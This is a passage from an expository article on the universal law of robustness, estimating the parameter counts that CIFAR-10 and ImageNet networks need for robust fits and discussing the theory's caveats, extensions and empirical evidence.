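On this reading, large CIFAR-10 networks already have enough parameters, but ImageNet networks would need about 190 billion. Several uncertainties make these estimates rough at best.

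The first is the noise. Since ε is at most σ², the factor ε/σ is at most σ, so cleaner labels lower the required size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If that share of labels in a two-class dataset were flipped at random, σ² would be 0.13, and the requirement for CIFAR-10 would fall from 150 million parameters to about 20 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting the difficult part of a learning problem as noise too, but they call their discussion of real data highly speculative.

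The effective dimension matters even more. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a few hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, and estimated that robust ImageNet models need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40. With that figure and 1.28 million images, nd is about 5 × 10⁷, and many existing networks have at least that many parameters. It is also unknown whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry, even approximately.

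In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) derived explicit constants for the theorem but did not try to make them as sharp as possible. With these constants, the theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 only for networks with fewer than about 190,000 parameters on ImageNet, or about 150 on CIFAR-10, even if the network fits completely random labels exactly. The larger figures in the table assume that the hidden constants are close to 1.

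The theorem also assumes inputs with a typical length of about 1, whereas a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a length closer to 30. So the Lipschitz constants in the table are not comparable with those of constrained networks such as LipNeXt.

### Without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and allowed any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The lower limit on the Lipschitz constant then loses its factor of √d and becomes ε√(n/p), again ignoring logarithms. About n parameters, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10, might therefore be enough for a smooth fit. They point out that networks with a million parameters, far fewer than the 1.5 × 10⁸ estimated under isoperimetry, can fit CIFAR-10's training images robustly.

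They also proved that the model's Lipschitz constant must be at least of order ε·n^(1/d), however large the model is, because noisy examples in a bounded space crowd together as their number grows. For CIFAR-10, the factor n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this limit has no practical effect. For ImageNet, the factor is only 1.4 even with 40 effective dimensions.

Wu and colleagues suggest that shrinking an overly large training set might improve robustness. This advice applies only to models that memorise noisy labels, and it conflicts with the gains adversarial training has made from hundreds of millions of generated images.

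*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from smooth functions to classifiers. It concludes that classifiers also need on the order of nd parameters to fit the training data while keeping their predictions stable.

### Why enough parameters may not be enough

The law sets a minimum size but doesn't guarantee that training a network of that size will produce a smooth function, or that a smooth function will classify new images correctly. For example, the function made of separate bumps has a small Lipschitz constant and fits every training label, but it is zero almost everywhere else.

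*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to performance on new data. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and training error R, an attacker with budget ρ can raise its training error to at most (√R + Lρ)². Its error on new data cannot be lower than the noise σ², with or without an attack. For example, if σ² = 0.1, R = 0 and Lρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.01, but the test error is at least 0.1. A smooth model that memorises noise therefore looks much more robust on its training set than it is on new inputs.

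A network can need far more parameters to be robustly accurate on new data than on its training data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that a ReLU network with roughly nd parameters can robustly classify n well-separated training examples, where d is the input dimension. They also constructed tasks in which robust accuracy on new examples requires a network exponentially large in d, even though a flat boundary separates the two classes.

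In these tasks, each input lies slightly above or below a point of a grid on a flat surface, and the side determines the class. An ordinary classifier only has to check the side. An attacker can push any input across the surface, so a robust classifier has to determine the class from the grid position instead. If the classes follow no pattern, it has to memorise the class of every position, and a grid with ten positions along each of nine axes has a billion of them.

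So even if the classes of photographs are well separated, as Yang and colleagues argue, an accurate and robust classifier may be too large to build. But the proof relies on an arbitrary arrangement of classes, and photographs of cats and dogs are surely more regular. Li and colleagues showed that if the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k rather than d, and that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. They conjecture that limited network size, rather than poor training methods, explains low robust accuracy in practice, but their theorem does not establish this for real images.

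A network's design can also prevent it from becoming more robust as it grows. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. Random-features models, which train only the last layer on top of fixed random layers, stayed fragile at every size. The other kind became robust once it had about nd parameters. Adding hidden units also does not improve robustness on the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied.

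In experiments, larger networks tend to be more robust. Bubeck and Sellke looked at the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Assuming an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. That is closer to the results than the 60,000 given by one parameter per example, but the assumed range is wide enough to make a rough match easy.

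CIFAR-10 shows no such jump. Bartoldson and colleagues' networks with 79 million and 366 million weights lie on either side of 1.5 × 10⁸, yet their robust accuracies differ by only about two points. The comparison is not a clean test, because they trained on generated images, which makes n much larger than 50,000. The law also does not apply to a network that never memorises the noise in its training labels, which may be the case for one trained on hundreds of millions of images. Bubeck and Sellke note that the same exception covers early stopping, which Rice and colleagues used against robust overfitting.
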